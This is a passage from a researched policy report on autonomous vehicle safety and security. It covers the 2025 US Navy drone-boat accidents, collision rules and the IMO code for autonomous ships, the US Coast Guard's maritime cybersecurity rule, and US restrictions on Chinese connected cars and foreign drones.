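Jamming can also affect other drones nearby. If police jam the control signal of a suspicious drone, a delivery drone in the area may lose contact with its operator too. If they jam GPS, both drones may lose their position, and the suspicious drone could come down on the crowd police were protecting. Agencies must submit a notice to the FBI's training centre before an operation and tell the FAA within five minutes of activating a system that can disable drones. A delivery drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 7.5 kilometres in five minutes. A traffic service could warn the drone's operator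 sooner if police also sent their notice to the service.

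## Navy drone boat accidents and the international code for autonomous ships

The US Navy is already sending crewless boats to sea while drone companies wait for the FAA's rule. Two accidents during the Navy's 2025 tests involved basic abilities, avoiding a stationary boat and staying idle under tow. Autonomous commercial cargo ships are being introduced more slowly, under an international code that is voluntary for now and does not apply to warships.

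### Two accidents in 2025

In July 2025 a drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat ran into its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported that August. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before it rides up onto the stalled boat. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats.

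During a test a few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea craft when the craft suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized. Rescuers pulled its captain from the water, and he declined medical attention.

A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external software that controlled them. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment, so the causes can be only partly separated.

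In the collision, the first boat's stall looks like a software fault, since officials were trying to fix one. It is less clear why the second boat did not avoid it. Its software may have failed to detect the drifting boat, or someone may have given it a bad command. An operator may also have made a mistake by letting it run at speed near a disabled boat, unless there was no time to stop it, since a boat doing 30 knots covers about 150 metres in 10 seconds.

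The towing accident was the software's fault if it opened the throttle unprompted, and the operators' fault if they sent a command to the wrong boat or left the engine able to accept commands during the tow. A switch that physically disconnects the throttle would have prevented the accident in each case.

The reported communication breakdown is a familiar problem when one company builds a vehicle and another writes its steering software. Each part may work as its designers intended, but the two may interpret a message differently, as happened with the mismatched data descriptions on DARPA's secure quadcopter. Testing each part separately will not reveal this fault.

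Nothing reported about either accident suggests an attack. But an intruder who stalled one boat in a fast-moving group might cause the same kind of collision without controlling the others.

### What the Navy changed

After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris. L3Harris supplied control software for some of the boats and said it stood behind its product's safety. Reuters did not report that this software had caused either accident. The Navy unit that bought the boats also came under review because of a series of setbacks. Before the collision, the Navy had dismissed the Navy unit's leader after its inspector general upheld a complaint against him.

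These were changes to contracts and management. The public accounts do not describe any technical fix, such as a throttle disconnect for towing or a rule that stops every boat when one fails.

The programmes have since grown. The Navy picked seven companies to compete for a medium-sized crewless vessel (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing*). By late September it had ordered 30 of the medium vessels. *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships* (Trevithick, 2026) called the order an important step in an area where the Navy had persistently struggled. A month later, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (Seck, 2026) reported the first deployment of one of the Navy's drone boats.

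On 8 June 2026 the Navy used a Saronic Corsair to rescue two crew members of an Army helicopter that had come down near the Strait of Hormuz, according to Walsh (2026) in *The Navy is spending billions to develop a new tool*. The rescue shows that these boats can do valuable work in a dangerous place, but not how often they stall.

### Why stopping is harder at sea

A drifting boat may be in the path of other vessels, whereas a robotaxi that stops on the shoulder is usually out of the way. Under the international collision rules, a ship that cannot manoeuvre because of an exceptional circumstance is "not under command". Other ships must keep clear of it, and it should display two red lights at night or two black balls by day. A crewless boat that loses all power may be unable to show either signal.

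Large ships respond so slowly that if a remote operator notices a danger late, even an instant command to stop may be useless.

Communications are also weaker at sea than on land. Far from the coast, a ship usually depends on satellite links, which can be slow, expensive or interrupted by bad weather. A remote operator may therefore have to choose between a few clear camera images and many poor ones, and with either could miss a small fishing boat that a person on the bridge would notice.

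Ships have few lanes or traffic lights to simplify navigation. They follow collision rules from 1972, which apply to both naval and merchant vessels and were written for ships with experienced people on the bridge. The rules require ships to keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing and to act in good time with regard for good seamanship, a standard they do not define in numbers.

### A crossing encounter in numbers

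Suppose an autonomous cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots. A tanker 5.7 nautical miles to the north-east is heading west at the same speed. Each ship is 4 miles from the point where their paths cross, so they will collide in 20 minutes. The compass bearing from one to the other stays constant, which is how sailors recognise the danger.

Because the tanker is on the cargo ship's starboard side, the cargo ship must give way and should avoid crossing ahead of the tanker. The tanker must at first keep its course and speed so that the cargo ship can predict where it will be.

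When two ships have equal speeds and are on a collision course, a turn by one of them rotates their relative motion by half the angle of the turn. If the cargo ship turns by an angle θ when the ships are a distance R apart, they will pass at a minimum distance of

d = R sin(θ/2)

This ignores the time the turn takes. A 5-degree turn at 5.7 miles would clear the tanker by only a quarter of a mile, and the tanker's crew might not notice the turn. To pass a mile clear, the cargo ship could turn 30 degrees at 3.9 miles or 60 degrees at 2 miles. The rules call for early and substantial action but do not specify a distance or angle.

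The ships are closing at 17 knots, so they take more than six minutes to go from 3.9 miles apart to 2. During that time, the tanker's crew cannot tell whether the cargo ship has failed to detect them or is planning a later, larger turn. The rules allow the tanker to act once it is apparent that the other ship is not responding properly, and require it to act once the cargo ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. A programmer has to choose a number to define each of these moments, which an experienced officer would identify by judgment.

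If the tanker turns 30 degrees to port just as the cargo ship correctly turns 30 degrees to starboard, the two turns cancel out and the ships remain on a collision course, now closing at 23 knots. Under the rules, the tanker must therefore avoid turning to port for a ship on its port side, if circumstances allow.

The textbook answer often isn't possible. Suppose a trawler is working to starboard of the cargo ship, the side to which the cargo ship would normally turn. The cargo ship must recognise from the trawler's lights or signal shapes that it is fishing, and keep clear of it too. Slowing down might avoid both the trawler and the tanker, but a loaded ship takes minutes to lose much speed. If fog comes in and the ships cannot see each other, different rules apply and the tanker no longer has a duty to hold its course. It is unclear from the rules whether a ship is "in sight" if only a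 camera can see it.

Engineers can run this encounter in a simulator thousands of times with different speeds and distances. Collisions are easy to count, but runs where the ships missed each other are harder to score. A programme that always keeps 3 miles away from other traffic would look safe in the open ocean but be useless in a busy strait. One that passes as close as experienced crews do may leave too little room for sensor error.

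Sea trials add real traffic and weather. In the second stage of MEGURI 2040, a Japanese project on fully autonomous ships, the trials involved four vessels and two remote centres, according to the International Maritime Organization's (IMO) *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The IMO did not record how many encounters the ships had or how many they mishandled. These counts matter because even a large trial provides limited evidence. If four ships each met 10 others a day for 75 days and handled all 3,000 encounters correctly, the 3/n bound would still be one mishandled encounter in 1,000, or one per ship every 100 days.

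### What the international code covers

The IMO adopted the code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July as a voluntary measure. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), and the IMO has invited governments to apply it to smaller ones where feasible. Few ships are fully crewless or remotely operated so far, but successful trials are becoming more common, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*.

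The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* sets goals and leaves most technical choices to designers. Under the code, an autonomous ship should be as safe as a conventional one and should obey the collision rules, and it has no privileges over other traffic. But the code gives no passing distances or time limits, so it does not settle the crossing problem. The flag state (the country where the ship is registered), or an organisation it recognises, has to decide whether a design is good enough.

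A company seeking approval first describes how and where the ship will operate. It then assesses the risks and tests the systems in simulation and at sea. If the ship can no longer operate within its stated limits, it should enter a "fallback state", the code's version of a safe stop, which its designers have chosen and tested in advance. Because no single response suits every situation, a ship may need several independent ones.

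The company should reassess the affected risks when it changes the equipment, the software or the way it uses the ship. Major modifications, including software updates that may affect security, can also require another survey. Reassessing only the affected risks saves time and resembles the quick validation that the White House asked for in 2020, but it works only if the company correctly identifies everything the change affects. An update to the satellite link, for example, might delay the commands that stop the engine.

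Several of the code's provisions address faults like those in the Navy's accidents. Under the code, the navigation system should work with the ship's other systems without conflicting commands, and the override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. There should also be measures to stop machinery from starting remotely while authorised people on board are working on it, although these would not necessarily protect the crew of a towing boat. None of these provisions binds the Navy, because the code excludes warships and government ships on non-commercial service.

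### The master and the remote control centre

Every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for it and can intervene. If people are on board, the master should be there too, not ashore in a remote operations centre. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be in charge at a time. Before taking over, the new master needs enough time and information to understand the situation.

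That last condition will be hard to meet in an emergency. In the crossing example, a master who took over when the ships were 2 miles apart would have seven minutes before the collision, and much less time to make a useful turn. The software would have to alert the master early, which is difficult if it has not detected the other ship.

Each centre should have a certificate for every ship it operates. Its operators should meet at least the international qualification standards for seafarers doing the same work, and have extra training in remote control. Only one location should control a ship at any moment, and both the ship and the centre should show which one it is, so that two operators don't give contradictory orders.

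The IMO code's chapter on crewing leaves safe staffing levels to the flag state and sets no maximum number of ships per master. It suggests that regulators may need to review a centre's approval when the centre takes on a second ship. Staffing levels should allow for a storm or a failed satellite link, when all of a centre's ships could need help at once, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco blackout.

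### Cybersecurity at sea

A hijacked control centre could endanger every ship it operates. The code therefore calls for detecting a breach early and having a separate way to cut off the centre's communications and control. The ship should then enter a fallback state or switch to another secure control location. It should reconnect to the original centre only after someone confirms that the centre is secure. Messages between ship and shore should come from authenticated sources.

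These measures are sensible but do not make a ship safe from interference. An attacker can still force it into a fallback state by jamming its link, perhaps in a narrow channel, and could spoof its satellite signals at the same time. The code calls for designers to consider events that affect several systems together, which should include this combination. Its list of tests includes simulations and tests of individual components and complete systems, but not trial attacks by professionals.

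American rules are more specific about ordinary computer security. The US Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025) applies to American-flagged ships that need a security plan and to many ports and offshore facilities. Owners must appoint a cybersecurity officer, use multifactor authentication, restrict administrator accounts and keep an inventory of connected systems. They must also, where feasible, change default passwords, which let researchers into two carmakers' login servers in 2026. If attackers are known to be exploiting a flaw in a critical system, the owner must patch it or add another protection without delay.

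The rule also requires penetration tests, which are simulated attacks, when owners renew their cybersecurity plans. Owners must tell the Coast Guard about every vulnerability the testers find. These results are stronger evidence of security than a certificate stating that the company follows good practice. But plans last five years, and an autonomous ship's software could change dozens of times between tests.

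The Coast Guard estimates the rule will cost industry and government a total of $1.2 billion. It asked whether to give ships another two to five years to comply, but the rule took effect for both ships and ports in July 2025. The agency was not yet approving cybersecurity plans in January 2026, according to its *Final Rule* (2026), a set of answers to common questions. Owners have until 16 July 2027 to complete their first assessments.

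This rule applies to ships that need a security plan, whether or not they have a crew. An American crewless cargo ship that needs one must therefore meet the same basic requirements as a crewed ship. The assessment must identify systems that affect the ship's operation, so the owner would probably have to include the remote centre. The rule would not cover a small survey boat that needs no security plan, even if an intruder could steer it into a ferry.

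Another gap is that the rule's security requirements do not apply to foreign ships, although those visiting American ports must report cyber incidents that create hazardous conditions. A crewless foreign ship could therefore arrive under the control of a centre that the Coast Guard has never inspected. International security rules still apply to it, but its flag state can choose not to use the new code while the code remains voluntary.

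The Coast Guard's rule and the IMO's code complement each other. The Coast Guard can enforce good password practice, but its general requirements do not specify how a ship should respond when an intruder takes control from the people steering it. The IMO's code covers that problem in detail but is not yet binding.

### A binding code by 2032

The IMO aims to adopt a mandatory version in 2030 and bring it into force in 2032. Before then it plans an "experience-building phase", in which countries will report how the voluntary code works in practice. In May 2026 the committee ran out of time to design this phase and put the task on the agenda for its December meeting.

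Several delegations considered the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. Delegations also raised the limited expertise of many developing countries, which may have to oversee these ships before they have the staff. The Cook Islands wanted more attention to seafarers who may lose their jobs. Others warned against putting the target date ahead of the quality of the rules.

Waiting also carries a risk, because companies may build ships and control centres to different national standards, then lobby to keep them when the binding code arrives. The delay will be most useful if countries report failures in a common format. One proposal before the IMO committee called for standardised data and strict deadlines, which would let regulators compare ships from different makers.

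### Whether military haste helps civilian ships

The Navy's urgency could help civilian shipping. Its orders pay for sensors, software and time at sea that commercial shipowners might not fund, and they bring in new shipbuilders. Some of the Navy's work on resisting jamming may also help protect ferries and cargo ships.

However, the Navy does not need the same kind of reliability as a merchant ship. Potter, Austin and Behning (2026) told Congress in *Department of the Navy Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* that medium crewless vessels would let commanders "make different risk decisions" than they would with traditional crewed warships. That is one of the main reasons to buy such vessels, since one can be lost without anyone dying.

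Suppose a mission needs eight boats and the Navy sends 10, each with a 10% chance of breaking down. If the breakdowns are independent, at least eight boats will finish 93% of the time, which a commander might accept. That calculation fails if all 10 boats have the same software fault. A cargo ship that broke down on one voyage in 10 would be a hazard to everyone around it, however many spare ships were available.

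Civilian regulators can use military experience only if they have access to it. The Navy has good reasons to hide how its boats resist jamming, but fewer reasons to hide how often they stall or fail to detect an obstacle. If it gave the Coast Guard counts of these failures and the hours its boats had spent at sea, the Coast Guard could use them in the IMO's experience-building phase without revealing how the boats fight. The Navy would benefit too, because its boats share the water with merchant ships whose crews need to know what a crewless vessel will do.

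## Restrictions on Chinese and other foreign vehicle technology

A manufacturer that can repair a vehicle remotely can also change it in ways the owner does not want, and a government may be able to order the manufacturer to do so. American officials worry most about China, which makes most of the world's small drones and many of its lidars and batteries. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. Since January 2025, the federal government has restricted Chinese technology in cars and foreign technology in drones, based mainly on where a product comes from and who controls its maker.

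### What a supplier could do under orders

A supplier that stays connected to a vehicle after selling it could pass on the data it receives, send an update with a hidden function, or cut off a service that the vehicle needs. The *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026*, a summary by Senator Bernie Moreno's office of the bill now before Congress, lists data flows and remote takeover among the dangers. The car's signature check would not stop a malicious update ordered by a foreign government, because the supplier receiving the order holds the signing key.

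There is good evidence that carmakers collect location data. The data supports navigation, emergency response, fleet management and personalised insurance rates, according to a Congressional Research Service passage quoted in PolicySoup's *S. 4429 (119th) Congressional Activities*. American carmakers collect it too. The Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2025 that General Motors had recorded some drivers' precise locations as often as every three seconds and sold the data without proper consent. GM settled the case. Chinese carmakers differ mainly in who can demand the data from them, and evidence that they collect locations does not show that Chinese intelligence has used them.

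In 2023, a team led from Ruhr University Bochum reported 16 vulnerabilities in drones from DJI, the Chinese company that leads the drone market. Some of these let an attacker crash a drone in flight, and DJI fixed them before the team published. Such flaws are weak evidence of intent, because a mistake and a deliberate back door can look the same in code. Researchers find similar flaws in American, European and Japanese vehicles.

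Some manufacturers can disable a vehicle remotely. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, tested a bus from the Chinese company Yutong. It found that Yutong could reach the battery and power controls over the mobile network to install updates and diagnose faults, and could in theory stop the bus. A Dutch bus in the same tests could not receive remote updates. The clearest example of someone using such a capability involves the American brand John Deere. In 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had stolen John Deere farm machinery from a Ukrainian dealer, then found that someone had locked it remotely.

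There is no well-documented public case of a Chinese manufacturer disabling vehicles abroad on Beijing's orders. NTD's *Bipartisan Legislation Announced to Ban Chinese Vehicles From American Roads* cites a 2024 warning from the FBI's director that Chinese hackers such as the Volt Typhoon group were preparing to disrupt American infrastructure, including transport. The warning is evidence of intent, but Volt Typhoon did not need Chinese equipment. The Justice Department said that most of the hijacked routers the group used were old models from two American companies, Cisco and Netgear.

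The lack of past sabotage is not very reassuring, because a government that could stop thousands of cars would probably save that ability for a crisis. Using it once would lead other countries to remove the equipment.

### The January 2025 rule for cars

The Commerce Department issued its connected-vehicle rule in the last week of the Biden administration, restricting two kinds of technology from suppliers that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The first is equipment that connects a car to the outside world, such as cellular modems and Wi-Fi and Bluetooth modules, and its software. The second is software that can drive a car without constant human supervision (Level 3 and above).

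The software restrictions begin with model year 2027, so they already affect new cars. The restrictions on connectivity hardware generally begin with model year 2030. Also from model year 2027, carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new cars containing the covered systems in the United States, even if they build the cars there.

Carmakers and hardware importers must file a declaration of conformity each year certifying that they have checked their supply chains, and must keep the supporting records for 10 years. The department had proposed requiring a bill of materials (a list of components and their suppliers) with each declaration but dropped this requirement from the final rule. Companies can still use such lists as evidence.

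Tracing where a car's components came from is harder than identifying its brand. Suppose a car contains software from 100 suppliers, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting where its code came from. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the carmaker's declaration could be wrong even if it was signed in good faith.

The rule has several exceptions, some of which matter for security:

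- It does not cover vehicles over 10,000 pounds, so a city bus like the one in Oslo would be exempt.
- It does not cover lidars, cameras or radars that only sense the surroundings. Such a sensor has no outside connection of its own, but it could still feed false data to the driving software.
- It excludes most open-source software, which anyone can inspect, and firmware, the low-level code that runs a particular chip. Altered firmware was what let the researchers in the 2015 Jeep attack reach the driving controls. The later hardware restrictions will exclude some of these chips, along with their firmware.
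- Software that a Chinese supplier finished before 17 March 2026 can stay in use if no company under Chinese control changes it afterwards. This spares carmakers a sudden rewrite, but the people who know the code best can no longer repair it.

The department can also authorise transactions that the rule would otherwise prohibit. According to a headline beside Stumpf's InsideEVs article *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*, the government let Volvo keep selling cars but refused Polestar. Both belong to the Chinese Geely group, so Chinese ownership alone did not decide the outcome.

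### The Connected Vehicle Security Act

A new administration could weaken or withdraw the Commerce Department's rule, and President Trump has invited Chinese carmakers to build cars in America. Senators Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill in April 2026 to put a broader ban into law. Representatives John Moolenaar and Debbie Dingell introduced an identical bill in the House in May, according to Akin Gump's *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime* (2026).

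That month a House committee voted 48 to 1 for another bill, with a section that would bar carmakers controlled by foreign adversaries. The section exempts certain manufacturers whose transactions comply with the Commerce rule (Holland & Knight, 2026).

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Moreno–Slotkin bill by voice vote on 22 July after debating how broad it should be. Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026) reports that Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, proposed an amendment to restore the Commerce Department's narrower definition of hardware. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, supported it. He argued that the bill would restrict foreign batteries when restricting their wireless communications would be enough, and that carmakers would have to buy General Motors batteries costing about $5,000 more per vehicle. Moreno replied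 that the industry had until 2030 to adapt. The committee rejected the amendment, 9 to 19.

Cruz also objected to barring any carmaker with more than 15% Chinese ownership. Chinese investors hold nearly 20% of Mercedes-Benz, which has factories in Alabama and South Carolina. Moreno said nobody intended to ban Mercedes and that the bill included "a robust waiver process". Cruz wanted officials to weigh several factors instead, as they do when reviewing foreign investments, but withdrew the amendment. He warned the bill would not pass the full Senate with a fixed limit.

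The sponsors planned to seek fast-track Senate approval on 24 September (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers to seek Senate approval of permanent US ban on Chinese cars*). They evidently did not get it, because *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (IANS, 2026) reported on 4 December that neither chamber had passed the bill.

By then the four sponsors had agreed on a common text. They announced the deal on 2 December, and Moolenaar's committee published it a day later as *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles from the U.S.* (2026). The House scheduled the bill for the week of 7 December under an expedited procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, or 290 votes if all 435 members vote. The Senate and the president would then have to approve it.

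The table compares the existing rule with the latest House text, as described in EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) and, for the ownership limits, St-Pierre's *Un accord bipartisan permet à la Chambre de voter sur l’interdiction des véhicules chinois* (2026).

| | Commerce rule of January 2025 | House text of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
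| Countries | China and Russia | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Software | From model year 2027 | From model year 2027 |
| Hardware | Connectivity equipment, generally from model year 2030 | Connectivity equipment and some battery electronics, from 1 January 2030 |
| Whole vehicles | Connected cars from makers under Chinese or Russian control, from model year 2027 | Vehicles designed or made mainly in a listed country, or by a "foreign entity of concern", from 1 January 2027 |
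| Chinese ownership | Judged by control | Limit of 20%, falling to 15% in 2030 |
| Duration | Until the department changes it | 15 years, with possible five-year extensions |

The new ownership limits only postpone the Mercedes problem. Chinese shareholders own just under 20% of the company, so it would pass at first. In 2030 it would need a waiver, or those shareholders would have to reduce their combined stake by about five percentage points. A fixed limit is quick to apply but measures influence poorly. Several passive investors with a combined 16% may have less say over a carmaker's update servers than one investor with 10% and a board seat.

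Waymo's newest robotaxi, the Ojai, illustrates the difference between banning whole vehicles and banning their connected parts. Geely's Zeekr brand builds it in China. Waymo says the vehicles arrive without Zeekr's connectivity equipment and that it installs its own driving system in the United States. That addresses the fear of remote control, although someone has to check the remaining electronics. The House text would still appear to bar further imports from January 2027 unless Waymo got an exception. The bill as introduced allowed the Commerce Department to authorise otherwise prohibited transactions, according to Congress Docket's *Prohibition on connected vehicles and other transactions that threaten economic or national security*.

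The civil penalty for a violation would be $1.5 million or five times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so it would exceed $1.5 million for any transaction above $300,000. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation.

### Foreign drones and the FCC's Covered List

The government restricts foreign drones through its rules on radio equipment. Almost any device that transmits needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can sell it in the United States. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, and it will not authorise new models of listed equipment.

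In December 2024 Congress gave those agencies a year to review the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel. If no agency completed a review, the FCC would have to list both companies' equipment. DJI repeatedly asked for the review to go ahead. Instead, a group of agencies convened by the White House concluded that foreign-made drones in general posed an unacceptable risk. On 22 December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones to the list, along with foreign-made components including flight controllers, radios, cameras, navigation systems, batteries and motors.

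This is much broader than the rule for cars because it covers products from allies as well as China. It is also milder for current owners, who can keep flying their drones. Shops can keep selling models the FCC had already authorised, so the effect grows as those models age and new ones cannot replace them.

In January 2026 the FCC exempted two groups of products, initially until the start of 2027. The first is drones and components that the military has vetted for security and placed on the Pentagon's Blue UAS list, which includes some foreign models. The second is products that meet the government's "Buy American" standard, which requires at least 65% of the cost of components to be domestic. Share of cost is a poor guide to security, since a drone could in principle meet the standard with an expensive American airframe and a cheap foreign radio.

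The Commerce Department had been preparing its own restrictions on Chinese drones but withdrew the proposal that same month. In February DJI asked the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit to overturn its listing, arguing that the FCC had exceeded its powers and had not given the company a fair chance to answer the allegations. DJI had already lost a separate case over the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The judge in that case found too little evidence that the Communist Party owned or controlled DJI, but upheld the designation partly because the company's drones have substantial military uses. Neither finding shows whether DJI drones send data to China.

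### Prices, shortages and police fleets

Losing Chinese drones would affect police and fire departments more than a ban on Chinese cars would affect most drivers, because high tariffs already keep nearly all of those cars out. DJI says that more than 80% of the roughly 1,800 state and local police and emergency agencies with drone programmes use its technology. The company has an interest in reporting a high figure, but few people dispute that it dominates the market.

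Florida has already tried to replace Chinese drones quickly. In April 2023 it stopped its public agencies from using them, grounding equipment that had cost about $200 million by a widely quoted estimate. The legislature provided $25 million for replacements. An Orlando police sergeant told legislators that approved drones had failed five times in 18 months, while the department's DJI drones had not failed at all. The sample is small and the sergeant did not compare flying hours, but reliability matters to a department that uses drones to find missing people.

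The Interior Department, which uses drones to fight wildfires, had a similar experience. In 2021 the Financial Times reported that, according to an internal memo, government-approved drones cost 8 to 14 times as much as the models the department had previously bought. American products have improved since then, and the gap has probably narrowed. Supporters of restrictions argue that it will narrow further once manufacturers can count on large orders. This is plausible, but a fire department that has to replace a drone this year would still pay current prices.

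Drones made by American companies can still depend on China. In October 2024, China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which then lost its main battery supplier and had to ration batteries to one per drone until it found others. China could limit how long police departments kept the drones in the air even though it had no access to their software. This supports producing batteries domestically, but it also shows that banning foreign components before replacements exist could cause the shortage the policy is supposed to prevent.

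For cars, the costs are harder to estimate. Cruz, an opponent of the bill, said the battery restrictions in an earlier version would add $5,000 to the price of each affected vehicle. At that figure, buyers would pay $5 billion more a year if carmakers sold a million affected vehicles annually. The latest version covers only certain electronic systems in the battery, and the Congressional Budget Office could not determine what the Senate version would cost companies. Buyers would also lose the chance of cheaper Chinese cars later. Chinese brands took 14.6% of the European market in September, according to Stumpf.

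The bill's sponsors see protecting American carmakers as a benefit. Slotkin said that "millions of jobs" were at stake, and Moreno has called Chinese cars "automotive fentanyl". The Teamsters and the United Auto Workers support the bill, as does MEMA, the parts suppliers' association, according to IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026). The car dealers' association, NADA (2026), supports the bill's goals but wants to minimise unintended consequences for dealers and jobs. Protecting an industry is a legitimate aim for Congress, but it makes the security argument harder to assess. A law meant only to prevent remote sabotage would not need to exclude a car that has no Chinese technology connecting it to the outside world.

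### Origin as a test of security

A regulator can check who owns a company far more quickly than it can test the company's software. If the only goal is to stop a foreign government from giving orders to a supplier, removing the supplier works even if a malicious function is well hidden. Code review can't guarantee this, because reviewers miss flaws and the next update may introduce new ones.

Origin also matters because one government could order many companies to act together. Accidental flaws in products from 10 unrelated manufacturers are unlikely to cause trouble on the same day, but if all 10 answer to one government, its orders could cause a common-cause failure across their products.

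Checking a vehicle's country of origin is a poor substitute for the quick security validation that the White House requested in 2020. A car with no Chinese parts can still have a default password on its login server. In December 2024 Der Spiegel reported that Volkswagen's software subsidiary had left data on about 800,000 electric cars exposed online, including the locations of many of them. A foreign intelligence service could have copied the data without any stake in Volkswagen. It could also try to buy drivers' locations from data brokers, although a Justice Department rule has restricted bulk sales to Chinese buyers since April 2025.

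Restricting products by country of origin can weaken security if companies comply by switching to a less competent supplier, or if owners keep old vehicles because the replacements cost too much. A regulator could reduce these risks by subjecting domestic and foreign products to the same attack tests, and by letting agencies phase out their existing equipment as tested alternatives become available.

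Technical controls can also limit what a foreign supplier can do. An American company could hold the update keys and run the servers, so that the supplier could not change a vehicle's software on its own. After its tests, Ruter planned stricter requirements for new buses, locally controlled firewalls, and a delay so its staff could inspect updates before they reached a bus. Inspection could miss a well-hidden function, and holding back updates would also delay urgent fixes. But these controls would protect the buses Ruter already owns, and they would work equally well whether a government or criminals had taken over the manufacturer's servers.
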